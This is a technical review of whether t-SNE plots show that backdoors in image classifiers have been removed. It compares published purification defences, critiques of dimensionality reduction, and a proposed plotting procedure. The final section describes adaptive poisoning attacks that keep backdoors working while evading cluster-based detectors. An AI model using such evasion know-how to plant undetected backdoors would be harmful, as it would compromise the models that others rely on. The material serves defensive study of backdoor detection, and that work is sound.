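Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, used t-SNE to explain a failed repair as well as a successful one. They studied the Blended attack, whose trigger is a faint picture mixed into the whole image, on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the ASR only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and the triggered test images still formed a cluster. Before each fine-tuning update, their method, FT-SAM, changes the weights in the direction that most increases the loss, with larger changes for larger weights, and then computes the update from the changed weights. This lowered the ASR to 4.91%,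 and the triggered images were "dispersed" and close to ordinary ones. Clean accuracy was about 92.5% after either method.

Zhu and colleagues write that the cluster explains the high ASR after ordinary fine-tuning. However, they describe the plotted features only as those of the "fully connected layer", which could mean the 512 numbers that enter the classifier or the ten class scores that leave it. If they plotted the scores, the plot shows little more than the model's predictions and would be expected to agree with the ASR.

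Huo and Wolter (2025) make the most explicit claim of removal, in *NT-ML*. Their defence trains one network on the poisoned data, then trains a second on the first network's output probabilities, leaving out each image's labelled class. Finally, the two networks learn from each other on a small set of clean images. Huo and Wolter plotted the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under the BadNets attack, with trucks as the target class and the trigger on 10% of the images in the other nine classes. They do not state how many points the plots contain.

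In the first network, the triggered images formed a cluster far from the clean ones. In the second network, before any training on clean images, they were "dispersed", and some had moved towards their original classes. In the purified network, the triggered images lay in the clusters of their original classes, "indicating that the backdoor has been successfully removed".

Readers can check these descriptions against the paper's tables. The ASR was 97.89% for the first network and 1.84% for the purified one, which fits the plots. But in the second network, where the triggered images had already dispersed, the ASR was still 91.17%. Huo and Wolter also write that the triggered images fall "completely" into the right clusters, yet the purified network mislabelled 12.28% of them. Most of that is probably ordinary error, since the network also mislabelled 10.94% of images without the trigger. They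 also looked at the network's internal response to one triggered image. They describe the activity around the patch as weakened after the repair, which doesn't specify how much remained.

Gai, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew a more cautious conclusion from a similar plot in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks*. They studied federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a network on their own data and a server merges the copies. Their defence, CLIP-Fed, discards suspicious copies and then trains the merged network to produce features closer to those of CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. They tested it against the BadNets attack on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes and plotted a ResNet-18's features, without saying which layer they came from. They added the trigger to 5% of the test images.

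Without a defence, most of the triggered images formed a separate cluster. After 50 and 200 epochs of training with CLIP-Fed, they were grouped with the clean images of their own classes. Gai and colleagues concluded that the defence had "weakened the association between triggers and target labels". The ASR was 80.17% without the defence and 4.01% with it. CLIP-Fed acts throughout training, so these plots compare two training runs, whereas the FT-SAM plots follow one backdoored network through a repair.

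### When success looks like a separate cluster

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that they could bring the ASR below 5% by retraining only the final classifier on clean images when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the training data. At lower poisoning rates, this failed against most attacks. To find out why, they plotted the features that enter the classifier of a ResNet-18 under the Blended attack, using half of the CIFAR-10 test set (5,000 images). The triggered images were clearly separate from the target class at 10% poisoning but overlapped with it at 1%.

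Their explanation was that a new classifier can distinguish triggered images from target-class images only if their features are separated. They tested this with FE-tuning, which forces the features to change by giving the network a new random classifier, freezing it and retraining everything else. Over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR was 15.11% after FE-tuning, compared with 90.91% after retraining only the classifier. FE-tuning reduced clean accuracy by about two and a half points more than retraining only the classifier did.

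Feature shift tuning, or FST, was meant to avoid that loss of accuracy. It also starts from a new random classifier, but it retrains the whole network and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = classification error on clean images + α **w** · **w**₀

Here **w** stands for the new classifier's weights, **w**₀ for the backdoored classifier's weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term pushes **w** away from **w**₀, which forces the features to shift as well. FST keeps the length of **w** fixed, because otherwise the loss could fall without limit as **w** grew in the direction opposite to **w**₀.

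At 1% poisoning, the triggered images overlapped with the target class in the t-SNE plot of the backdoored network, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.12%. They still overlapped after ordinary fine-tuning (82.36% ASR) and after fine-tuning from a new random classifier (61.23%), but were clearly separate after FE-tuning (8.50%) and FST (0.19%). FST also separated them in a network whose attacker had deliberately prevented a visible cluster.

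The experiments support the claim that moving the features helps. They give less support to the idea that a separate cluster is necessary, since NT-ML reached a low ASR with the triggered images back in their original classes. They also contradict the explanation in the FT-SAM paper, because a cluster that appears alongside an ASR of 0.19% can't by itself explain an ASR of 82%.

### The side of the boundary

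Both kinds of success are possible because the ASR depends only on which side of the classifier's boundaries the features lie. The boundary between two classes is the set of features that give both the same score. The classifier assigns an image to the target class if the image's features lie on the target's side of every boundary, whether or not they have close neighbours there.

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with aeroplanes near (4, 0) and frogs near (0, 4). The first feature is the aeroplane score and the second is the frog score. The trigger moves frogs to about (6, 5), where they form a third cluster roughly as far from the aeroplanes as from the other frogs. The network classifies them as aeroplanes because 6 is greater than 5.

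A defender retrains the classifier, and the frog score becomes 1.3 times the second feature. Ordinary aeroplanes still score 4 as aeroplanes and 0 as frogs, and ordinary frogs score 5.2 as frogs and 0 as aeroplanes. But triggered frogs now score 6.5 as frogs and 6 as aeroplanes, so the ASR drops from 100% to 0%, although no point has moved.

Min and colleagues found this in a real network. With 10% poisoning, the Blended attack had an ASR of almost 100%, and retraining only the classifier brought it below 5%. Because this leaves the features unchanged, a t-SNE plot of them would look the same before and after purification, including the separate cluster, and would not show the drop in ASR.

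### Four places where triggered images can appear

The published plots show triggered images in a separate cluster, in the target class, in their original classes, or scattered across the plot. Three of these four patterns occur with both high and low attack success rates.

| Position of the triggered images | Network | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cluster | Backdoored, before NT-ML | BadNets | 97.89% |
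| Separate cluster | Purified with FST | Blended, 1% poisoning | 0.19% |
| In the target class | Backdoored, before FST | Blended, 1% poisoning | 98.12% |
| In the target class | Purified with MCLDef | Label-consistent | 0.24% |
| In their original classes | Purified with NT-ML | BadNets | 1.84% |
| Scattered | Partway through NT-ML | BadNets | 91.17% |
| Scattered | Purified with FT-SAM | Blended, 10% poisoning | 4.91% |

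A separate cluster of triggered images is good evidence that the features still encode the trigger. Photographs of frogs, ships and horses have little in common except the patch, so the patch is probably why they cluster together. The cluster does not show which label the network gives them. A reader cannot infer the label from the nearest class on the map either, because t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between clusters.

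When triggered images lie in the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) is usually high, because a classifier that recognises the target class tends to give the same label to images with similar features. But the plot can overstate how often the attack works. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in networks that learn features from unlabelled photographs. They plotted 500 clean and 50 triggered images from ten classes. The triggered images lay close to the target class in the backdoored network but were spread out in a clean reference model.

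The caption gives the target class as tabby cats, but the text gives it as Rottweilers. In the paper's main experiment, the backdoored network wrongly labelled 1,480 of about 5,000 triggered images as tabby cats when the target was tabby cats, and 458 as Rottweilers when the target was Rottweilers. Whichever class was the target in the plot, the attack probably failed on at least two thirds of the images, even though the triggered points appear to have gathered around the target.

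The low ASR for the target class in the table has a different cause. The label-consistent attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, and Yue and colleagues plotted those poisoned images. After the repair, they lay in the target class because they belong there. The ASR counts triggered images from the other classes. The plot contains none of these, so it can't show whether the attack still works.

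Of the four pictures, a return to the original classes is the best evidence of a repair. It suggests that a triggered frog has much the same features as any other frog, and in these papers it appears only when the ASR is low. A high ASR is still conceivable, because a shift that is small compared with the normal variation among frogs could move triggered frogs across the decision boundary if it pointed in the right direction. The picture also covers only one trigger and one layer, and it doesn't show how easily further training could restore the backdoor.

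Many plots could not show triggered images returning to their original classes, even if it happened, because they don't mark what those classes were. In the plots for MCLDef, FT-SAM and FST, every triggered image is plain black, so a triggered ship among the frogs looks the same as a triggered frog. By contrast, Huo and Wolter label the triggered images of each class with a letter code, and Gai and colleagues draw a black outline around triggered points.

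Scattered triggered images in a t-SNE plot suggest that the trigger no longer dominates the features. The images may have returned to their own classes, spread over the wrong ones, or stayed on the target class's side of the decision boundary, as most did partway through NT-ML. Robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network gives their true label, distinguishes these cases.

After NT-ML purified a network attacked with Refool, which uses a reflection as its trigger, the ASR was 3.62%, but only 43.67% of triggered images received their true label (the robust accuracy), compared with 82.71% of ordinary images. Huo and Wolter suggest that the reflections make the images hard to recognise. Their t-SNE plots show triggered images returning neatly to their original classes, but the plots cover only BadNets, where the robust accuracy was 87.72%, and the same may not hold for the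 other attacks they tested.

### Two panels, two separate fits

t-SNE normally arranges the two panels separately, although showing them side by side encourages readers to follow the triggered images from one to the other as if they were on a single map. Its loss depends only on the distances between points on the plane, so turning, shifting or flipping the whole map doesn't change it. If a cluster is at the top left of one panel and the bottom right of the next, the only difference may be how the map is turned.

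Cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters can't be compared across panels either, because t-SNE discards the overall scale of the features and can exaggerate clusters. If the triggered cluster is twice as far from the frogs in the second panel as in the first, the trigger's effect on the features may have grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

The images plotted can also differ between panels. Yue and colleagues plotted backdoored networks using only the training data, but added the 5% of clean images used for the repair to their plots of purified networks. Each point's position depends on all the others, so some of the difference between the panels may come from the added images. The captions and discussions of the MCLDef, FT-SAM, FST, NT-ML and CLIP-Fed plots don't give the perplexity, number of steps or random seed, so a reader can't tell whether these were the same in each panel.

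Comparing which images lie together is safer. A researcher can do this without a plot by finding each triggered image's nearest neighbours in the full feature space and counting how many carry the trigger. With 500 triggered images and 5,000 ordinary ones from the same mix of classes, about 9% of the neighbours would be triggered images if the trigger had no effect on the features, and close to 100% would be if the triggered images formed a tight separate cluster. Unlike a gap on a t-SNE plot, this percentage has the same meaning in both networks.

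Another option is a joint fit, in which t-SNE runs on the features from both networks together and places them on one map. Each image then appears twice, once for the backdoored network and once for the purified one. A joint fit makes sense only if each feature has the same role in both networks, because t-SNE compares the first feature in one with the first feature in the other, and so on.

That assumption is reasonable when the purified network is a lightly altered copy of the backdoored one. If the defender retrains only the classifier, the features are identical and each pair of points should coincide. MCLDef also suits a joint map, because its loss directly compares the two networks' features. FST is less suitable because it is designed to change the features. A joint map should include ordinary images as a control. If they have moved as far as the triggered ones, the movement is not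 specific to the backdoor.

A joint fit usually makes no sense for networks that started from different random weights, such as a backdoored network and an independently trained clean reference model, because the order of the features in each is arbitrary. Suppose two networks differ only in the order of their features, so that one represents an aeroplane as (3, 0) and the other as (0, 3), with the classifier's weights swapped to match. The networks give identical predictions for every image, but a joint fit would treat the two aeroplanes as 4.2 units apart and could draw the networks as separate clusters. Comparing such networks requires a measure that ignores the order of the features, such as centred kernel alignment.

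CLIP-Fed pulls the defended network's features towards CLIP's, so those two models could reasonably share a t-SNE map. That reasoning doesn't apply to the undefended network in the same set of panels, because its features were not aligned with either model's.

Even when a joint fit is valid, distances on the t-SNE map do not reliably measure distances between features. A researcher can measure how far the trigger moves an image by computing the distance between the image's features with and without the patch, then dividing it by the typical distance between the features of two ordinary images. This ratio can be compared across networks even if their features differ in order or scale.

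### What a plot adds to the ASR

Plotting triggered images and measuring the ASR both require the trigger, so a defender who can make the plot can also measure the ASR. A defender may not have the trigger, which is why Min and colleagues designed FST to work on the classifier's weights, which a defender can always see.

A t-SNE plot is also less precise than the ASR. If the CLIP-Fed plots use all 10,000 test images, they contain 500 triggered ones, and an ASR of 4% would correspond to about 20 points. A reader would struggle to find them and could not tell from their positions alone which side of the decision boundary they were on.

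A plot is more useful when it points to a different conclusion from the ASR. After FST, an ASR of 0.19% suggests that the backdoor is gone, but the separate cluster shows that the network still distinguishes images with the trigger from images without it. FST also leaves a high backdoor existence coefficient, which measures how much backdoor-related activity remains. Min and colleagues present the cluster as a sign of success, but it is therefore also a reason to examine the repair more closely.

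Plots can also suggest explanations. The FST plots showed a difference between 10% and 1% poisoning, which gave Min and colleagues an idea they could test by changing the features and measuring the ASR. Plots that accompany claims of removal contribute less. For NT-ML, the ASR and robust accuracy already show that most triggered images receive their true labels. In the plot, the features of these images also appear to have returned, and counting neighbours in the feature space could confirm this.

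A defender who doesn't know the trigger could draw the plot with a reconstructed one. The plot would then show how the network responds to the reconstruction, which may differ from the attacker's trigger. Yue and colleagues measured how much this difference affects the repair itself by giving MCLDef the real trigger instead of its reconstruction. Against BadNets, the ASR after repair fell from 2.22% to 0.66%. Against SIG, whose trigger is a wave pattern over the whole image, clean accuracy after repair rose from about 74% to 82%.

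## Experiments and surveys on misleading t-SNE plots

Researchers have checked t-SNE plots against the original data in fields including fraud detection, biology and text analysis. None of the experiments below involved a backdoor, but several test the inference, made in purification papers, that mixing on a plot is a sign of mixing in the features.

### Small groups and added points

Bergam and colleagues plotted the financial records of 5,050 users, 50 of whom were committing fraud. Each record had 30 features, and every fraudulent user was an outlier, meaning a flat boundary could separate that user from all the regular ones. A PCA plot kept most of the fraudulent users apart, but the t-SNE plot mixed them in with everyone else.

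After a repair, the triggered images on which the backdoor still works may form a similarly small group. If the ASR is 2%, a plot with 500 triggered images contains about ten that the network still classifies as the target class. At a perplexity of 30, the t-SNE neighbourhood of each of these images must include images besides the other nine, and those images also pull its point towards them in the plot.

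The comparison with fraud has limits. Fraudulent users may have little in common, whereas triggered images share a patch that often makes them one another's nearest neighbours, which t-SNE is designed to keep together. A researcher can also add the trigger to as many test images as necessary for the plot. The fraud case is most relevant after a partial repair that has broken up the cluster and left a few images far from the rest, in different directions.

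The number of triggered images matters for a PCA plot too. Suppose the trigger moves a share *f* of the images by the same vector **d**. Along the direction of **d**, this adds

variance = f(1 − f) ‖**d**‖²

Raising the share of images that carry the trigger from 1% to 50% increases the factor f(1 − f) about 25-fold, from 0.0099 to 0.25, so the shift is much more likely to show up in the two directions that PCA plots.

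Points that lie between groups can distort a t-SNE plot more than distant outliers can. A single central point destroyed both clusters in Bergam and colleagues' plot of 400 points, and it had the same effect in datasets of 1,000 and 5,000 points. A single point affected UMAP less, though adding several could still change the shape of its clusters.

The same team also used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which a language model had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They made each artificial point by averaging the centre of one of two broad clusters with ten randomly chosen articles. Adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the real articles on the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 points far outside the data did not weaken the clusters.

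In a purified network, triggered images whose features fall between classes could blur the classes of the ordinary images, as the 220 added points did. Bergam and colleagues designed their points to do damage, so triggered images may well be less harmful. A researcher can check for this effect by making a second plot of the ordinary images alone.

### Clusters that t-SNE misses

t-SNE can also miss clusters when nobody has tampered with the data. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, presented five datasets where this happened, ranging from 58,000 records with nine features to 11 million simulated particle collisions with 28. To confirm that each dataset had clusters, they sorted its table of neighbour similarities by cluster and found blocks of high values along the diagonal. They ran t-SNE for ten times the default number of steps. Three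 of the plots looked like a diamond full of small fragments, one like a ball and one like a hairball.

On the three smallest datasets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two other optimisation algorithms. The algorithms often reached a lower loss, but the clusters were no clearer. Stochastic cluster embedding, a different method, did show the clusters, although its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss on all three datasets. The problem was therefore t-SNE's loss function, and a lower loss does not guarantee a more accurate picture of the groups.

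They also checked whether real data meet the conditions of the two clustering guarantees. In a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within a cluster were less similar than Linderman and Steinerberger's proof requires. None of the seven datasets tested had the separation between clusters that Arora and colleagues require, at any value of γ.

The five datasets contain many more points than the plots in purification papers, which have thousands. Plots of CIFAR-10 networks also usually show the ten classes. Yang and colleagues' results show that t-SNE can miss clusters in ordinary data at reasonable settings, but they don't establish how often this happens with network features.

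### Mixing on the plot and in the data

The closest parallel to a purification plot comes from biology, where researchers often merge measurements of cells from two experiments, correct for differences between the experiments, and check a two-dimensional plot to see whether the cells have mixed. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared such plots with the full data by counting how many of each cell's nearest neighbours came from the same experiment.

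The cells came from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb. When the data were scaled one way, the two groups were well mixed in the full data but less mixed on the plot. When they were scaled another way, the full data contained completely unmixed populations, but the groups looked well mixed on the plot. The second kind of error would make a failed repair look successful, because triggered images could blend in with the others on the plot while remaining separate in the features.

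Chari and Pachter also compared two methods for merging datasets of pancreatic cells. Both methods mixed the datasets to a similar degree in the full data, but on the plots one appeared to have succeeded and the other to have failed. The main plots used UMAP, but t-SNE produced similar distortions. Ranking several defences by how thoroughly the triggered images disperse on each plot could lead to the same mistake.

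They argued more broadly that two-dimensional plots lose too much information to be useful even for exploration. For each cell, they compared its 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, which is the share of neighbours on either list that are not on both, was above 0.7. This corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. They also built a method that forces data into the shape of an elephant, and by their measures of distance, its plots were about as faithful to the data as those of t-SNE and UMAP.

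Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that those measures only assess how well a plot preserves distances, which t-SNE is not designed to do. They instead predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the plot. The predictions were more than 90% accurate with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% accurate with two-dimensional PCA and the elephant. However, on every plot, fewer than 40% of these neighbours were among the cell's ten nearest in the full data. The reply addressed only the elephant argument, not the experiments on mixing.

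Both sets of results can be true, because t-SNE often replaces a cell's true neighbours with other cells of the same type. On a plot of CIFAR-10 features, a triggered image of a frog that has returned to its class will probably appear among other frogs. Showing that the backdoor is gone requires a finer distinction between frogs with and without the trigger, which the plot may lose even when it shows the classes correctly.

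An experiment by Li and Mossel shows how t-SNE can lose detail within clusters. They drew 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. t-SNE showed the caps as two clusters, but when they coloured the points by another coordinate, the colours showed no order within either cluster. A plot could similarly hide a moderate shift between frog images with and without the trigger. The sphere is a hard case, though, because its points spread evenly within each cap. Triggered images that formed a distinct subgroup might be easier to see.

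t-SNE can also make an uncertain position look certain. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) applied it to the features of CIFAR-10 images and measured how far each point jumped on the plot when its features changed moderately. Large jumps identified images whose class was ambiguous although their place on the plot looked clear. De Bodt and colleagues describe the same problem in genetics, where a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster instead of between two. By the same process, a triggered image halfway between frogs and aeroplanes could appear deep inside the frog cluster, as if the repair had fully succeeded.

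### Why repeating the run is not enough

t-SNE and UMAP can give different plots from different random starts, so an obvious check is to run the program again and see whether the pattern persists. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, tested how much such plots vary. They ran UMAP at its default settings on 31 datasets, 1,000 times each for those with fewer than 100,000 points, and then aligned the results to measure how far the points moved.

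The plots varied much more between runs for some datasets than for others. For one set of points arranged in circles, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two people with the same data and settings could have reached different conclusions if each had run t-SNE only once.

A second dataset was a single bell-shaped cloud in three dimensions. UMAP showed denser and sparser patches that do not exist in the distribution, in nearly the same places every time, so the median of 1,000 aligned runs looked almost identical to one run. A researcher who repeated the run would have become more confident in a false pattern.

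The reason is that a new random seed changes how the program arranges the points but leaves the points, and any chance clumps among them, the same. The argument also applies to t-SNE, although Nylund and colleagues did not test it. t-SNE computes neighbour probabilities from the features and the perplexity, so every run fits its layout to the same probabilities. If the program starts from a PCA layout, a new seed may change very little.

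Nylund and colleagues suggest altering the data slightly before each run by adding noise or taking a random subset. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns without greatly affecting the usual quality scores. For a backdoor plot, the simplest equivalent is to use a new sample of test images. A pattern that disappears with the new images was probably due to chance in the first sample.

Plotting new images will not expose an error that t-SNE makes every time. If t-SNE tends to absorb small groups of outliers into larger clusters, as it did with the fraudulent users, it may do so in every sample. Detecting this error requires a measurement in the original feature space.

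### How researchers use the plots

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, examined how scientists outside computer science use PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and related methods. They first counted 21,249 papers that cited at least one of 78 such methods, most often t-SNE, PCA and UMAP. They then read 71 papers closely: 20 in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics.

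The smaller sample came from a search that returned 52,141 papers. Cashman and colleagues kept those with more than five citations, drew 500 at random from each field, and discarded papers that had no plot or whose full text was not easy to obtain. Four of the researchers then each picked five papers per field at random, and the team later removed nine that belonged to other fields. They developed their categories from an earlier, looser set of papers and used these categories to record each paper's data, plot design, interpretation of the plot and purpose.

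The most common way of reading a plot was to compare several clusters, which 46 of the 71 papers (65%) did. Thirty-four papers (48%) gave meaning to whole regions or axes, and five (7%) discussed outliers. These categories overlap. The percentages are not error rates, and most of the papers used PCA, whose axes and distances have a definite meaning. Cashman and colleagues write that papers commonly read distances between clusters in plots whose method does not preserve them, but they don't give a count.

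They also found that papers often left out settings such as perplexity. Most authors probably used the defaults, but readers cannot rule out that some tried many values and kept the most convenient plot.

In the most common workflow, authors coloured the points by a known category and took visible separation as confirmation that the measurements could distinguish the categories. Purification papers do this with their plots of backdoored networks. For purified networks, the authors instead take mixing as evidence that no separation remains. This inference is harder to support, because any method that reduces 512 dimensions to two can produce mixing simply by discarding information.

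Visualisation specialists also misuse t-SNE plots. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers to find out how widespread the misuse is, and they describe it as increasingly common. Their main example is again the use of t-SNE and UMAP plots to study relationships between clusters.

*J-PLUS* (2026), a search for unusual objects in a sky survey, uses t-SNE more carefully. The astronomers tuned the perplexity so that objects with similar known classifications would appear together. Because this tuning favoured such groups, the plot alone would be poor evidence for them. But the astronomers treated the groups as candidates and checked them against other databases and the objects' measured light. A backdoor researcher who tuned the perplexity until the triggered images blended in would need the same kind of outside check.

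### What the plots are good for

De Bodt and colleagues value these plots as a source of hypotheses and give examples from their own work. One plot revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and another revealed a common precursor of two cell types. They also point out that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, though they too require subjective choices and arguably distort the data more by forcing every point into a category.

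This defence suits the search for a backdoor better than the claim that one has been removed. If someone plots the features of a training set and notices an unexpected cluster, they can look at the images and may find a patch in the corner of each one. The plot was still useful even if it exaggerated the gap between clusters. A claim that a backdoor has been removed is a conclusion, so it needs evidence beyond the plot.

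De Bodt and colleagues give 20 recommendations. They advise researchers to vary settings that change what the plot emphasises, such as the perplexity, but usually to leave the optimisation settings at their defaults. They also advise doing any clustering or classification in more than two dimensions. They say a paper should report software versions and settings, list the other values tried, and show alternative plots in a supplement. If the argument relies heavily on a plot, the paper should also report a measure of the plot's quality, such as the share of nearest neighbours it preserves.

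Other recommendations concern how the plot is drawn. Tick marks are better left out because they suggest that distances are measurable. Both axes should have the same scale. Points drawn last can cover the ones underneath, so a random drawing order is safer. This matters when a plot shows hundreds of black triggered points on top of coloured ordinary ones.

### Plotting a backdoored and a purified network

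These findings suggest a procedure for a researcher who has the trigger, the backdoored network, its purified version and a clean reference model. The numbers below are for CIFAR-10 with aeroplanes as the target class.

1. Choose the images before making any plot. From each of the nine other classes, draw 200 test images at random, add the trigger to 100 and leave the other 100 unchanged. Add 100 ordinary aeroplanes. This gives 1,900 images, of which 900 carry the trigger.
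2. Pass the same 1,900 images through all three networks and record the features that enter the final classifier. Treat the features identically in each case, including any reduction with PCA.
3. Run t-SNE separately on each network's features at perplexities of 10, 30 and 100, with five random starts for each. That makes 15 plots per network. Decide in advance which one to print, for example the first run at perplexity 30, and put the others in a supplement.
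4. Repeat the process with new images. The test set has 1,000 images per class, enough for five sets that do not overlap.
5. Make a PCA plot for each network and state how much of the variance each axis captures.
6. Measure the separation between triggered and ordinary images in all 512 dimensions, and print the results beside the plots.

The printed figure then has three t-SNE panels, for the backdoored, purified and clean networks, with the PCA plots alongside. Colour can show each image's original class and marker shape whether it carries the trigger, so a reader can see whether frog images with the trigger are back among the other frog images.

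Using different images for the triggered and ordinary groups keeps the neighbour count simple. If the figure included each image both with and without the patch, a triggered image's nearest neighbour after a good repair would often be its own unpatched copy. With separate images, each triggered frog shares its class with 99 other triggered frogs and 100 ordinary ones, so about half of its nearest neighbours should carry the trigger if the trigger has no effect on the features.

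Differences between classes can outweigh the trigger's effect on the silhouette score. The solution is to compute the score within each class, with triggered and ordinary images as the two groups, and then average over the nine classes.

A consistent shift can exist even when the silhouette score is near zero. Suppose the 512 features of ordinary frog images vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger adds 0.2 to every feature. Two ordinary images are then typically about √1,024 = 32.0 units apart, and a triggered image is about √1,044.5 = 32.3 units from an ordinary one, so the silhouette score is only about 0.01. But the trigger raises the sum of the 512 features by 102.4, while the standard deviation of that sum is only 22.6. A threshold halfway between the two average sums would correctly classify about 99% of the images as triggered or ordinary.

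A simple classifier can detect such a shift. Cashman and colleagues recommend training one to test whether high-dimensional data can distinguish two groups, because it can use information that a two-dimensional plot discards. The researcher would train it on the features of some triggered and ordinary images and test it on others. If the test set had equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% would mean that the classifier could not detect the trigger from those features.

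The clean reference model provides a baseline, because a classifier may detect even an ordinary network's response to the patch. If the classifier identifies triggered images with 70% accuracy from the clean network's features and 72% from the purified network's, the small difference gives little reason to suspect a remaining backdoor. An accuracy of 99% for the purified network would be a reason to investigate further, even if its t-SNE plot showed perfect mixing. Clean networks vary between training runs, so a better test is whether the purified network's accuracy falls within the range of several clean networks.

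## Backdoors that form no visible cluster

When a cluster of triggered images disappears after a repair, that is evidence of removal only if a working backdoor would have kept the cluster visible. Many backdoors produce such a cluster, and several detection methods depend on it. But some backdoors work nearly every time even though their triggered images blend in with ordinary images of the target class even before any repair.

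### Why poisoned samples usually cluster

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), an early version of a paper by Qi, Xie and colleagues, defines latent separability class by class. Among the training images labelled as the target class, the poisoned and clean ones form two separate clusters in the features, while the images of any other class form only one.

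*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains why a backdoored network's activity differs between clean and poisoned images that it gives the same label. The network labels a real aeroplane "aeroplane" because it finds the features of an aeroplane. It gives a patched frog the same label because it finds the features of a frog together with the trigger.

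Qi and colleagues discuss two explanations for why the gap is often so wide. One is that the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image. If the network scores an ordinary frog image 10 points higher for "frog" than for "aeroplane", the trigger has to change that difference by more than 10. It also has to work on the most obvious frogs, so training favours a large shift. The other explanation is that spotting a patch has little to do with telling animals from vehicles, so the network can learn it as a shortcut with separate features. Both explanations could be true of the same network.

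### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Chen and colleagues used the clusters to find poisoned training samples. In their method, activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample. For each label, the defender then reduces the activations to fewer dimensions and divides the samples into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. In experiments on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, k-means almost always separated poisoned samples from legitimate ones.

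However, k-means returns two groups whether or not anything is poisoned, so the defender needs a further test. Chen and colleagues proposed three:

- Compare the sizes of the groups. Clean classes tended to split about evenly, while a poisoned class had one small group.
- Compute the silhouette score. They suggested treating a class as poisoned above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
- Retrain the network without the suspect group and see how it labels those images. If it calls most of the supposed aeroplanes frogs, they are probably poisoned.

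The silhouette test can fail badly without a clean baseline. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied it to networks that nobody had poisoned, using patterns that happened to act like triggers. The paper reports that sets of only clean images often scored as high as sets that included triggered ones, and many scored higher.

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, use a single direction instead of two groups. For each class, the defender finds the direction **v** along which the features vary most, as in PCA, and gives each image the score

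score = ( **v** · (**z** − **z̄**) )²

where **z̄** is the average of the class's features. The defender discards the images with the highest scores.

PCA works best when the trigger causes most of the variation in the target class. With 150 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, shifting the poisoned images' features by **d** adds only about 2.8% of ‖**d**‖² to the variance. If the features otherwise vary little along **d**, the shift has to be about six times the standard deviation along the class's main direction of variation before it dominates the first principal component. A smaller shift may still be enough for the backdoor to work.

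Defences still rely on the clusters. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a defence that looks for two clusters in the features of the target class to separate poisoned samples from benign ones. The paper illustrates the clusters with t-SNE.

### A working backdoor whose cluster merges

Earlier attacks had hidden the clusters by controlling the whole training process. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who could alter only a small part of the training data could do the same. They changed the poisoning to make the network less likely to learn a strong trigger signal or a separate rule for it.

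The later experiments on CIFAR-10 used 150 mislabelled samples per attack and a ResNet-20, a small image network. Adap-Blend, whose trigger is a faint picture over the whole image, had an attack success rate of 76.5%. Adap-Patch, which uses several smaller patterns, had a rate of 97.5%. Clean accuracy was about 92% in both cases. SPECTRE, a stronger detection method related to spectral signatures, found 6.9% of the mislabelled samples from Adap-Blend and none from Adap-Patch.

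Qi and colleagues also ran an ordinary attack with the same triggers as Adap-Patch, so the comparison isolates the effect of the change in poisoning. The table includes SCAn, a statistical test for whether a class contains two groups.

| Measurement | Ordinary attack | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Poisoned samples found by spectral signatures | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Found by activation clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% |
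| Found by SCAn | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Found by SPECTRE | 94.7% | 0.0% |

The backdoor works almost equally well in both networks, but three of the four detectors find far fewer poisoned samples in the second. Activation clustering finds none in either, so its failure alone doesn't show that the clusters have merged. When only 3% of a class is poisoned, k-means may fit better by splitting the clean images.

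The amount of merging depends on the network. Spectral signatures found 59.3% of Adap-Blend's mislabelled samples in a VGG-16, an older and larger design, compared with 3.3% in a MobileNet-V2.

### PCA, t-SNE and a view that uses the labels

Qi and colleagues' PCA plots of the features show two clusters for the ordinary attacks and much less separation for the adaptive ones. They also made t-SNE plots of WaNet, Refool and SIG, three attacks with more elaborate triggers. The poisoned samples were clearly separate in all three, so an elaborate trigger doesn't necessarily hide the cluster.

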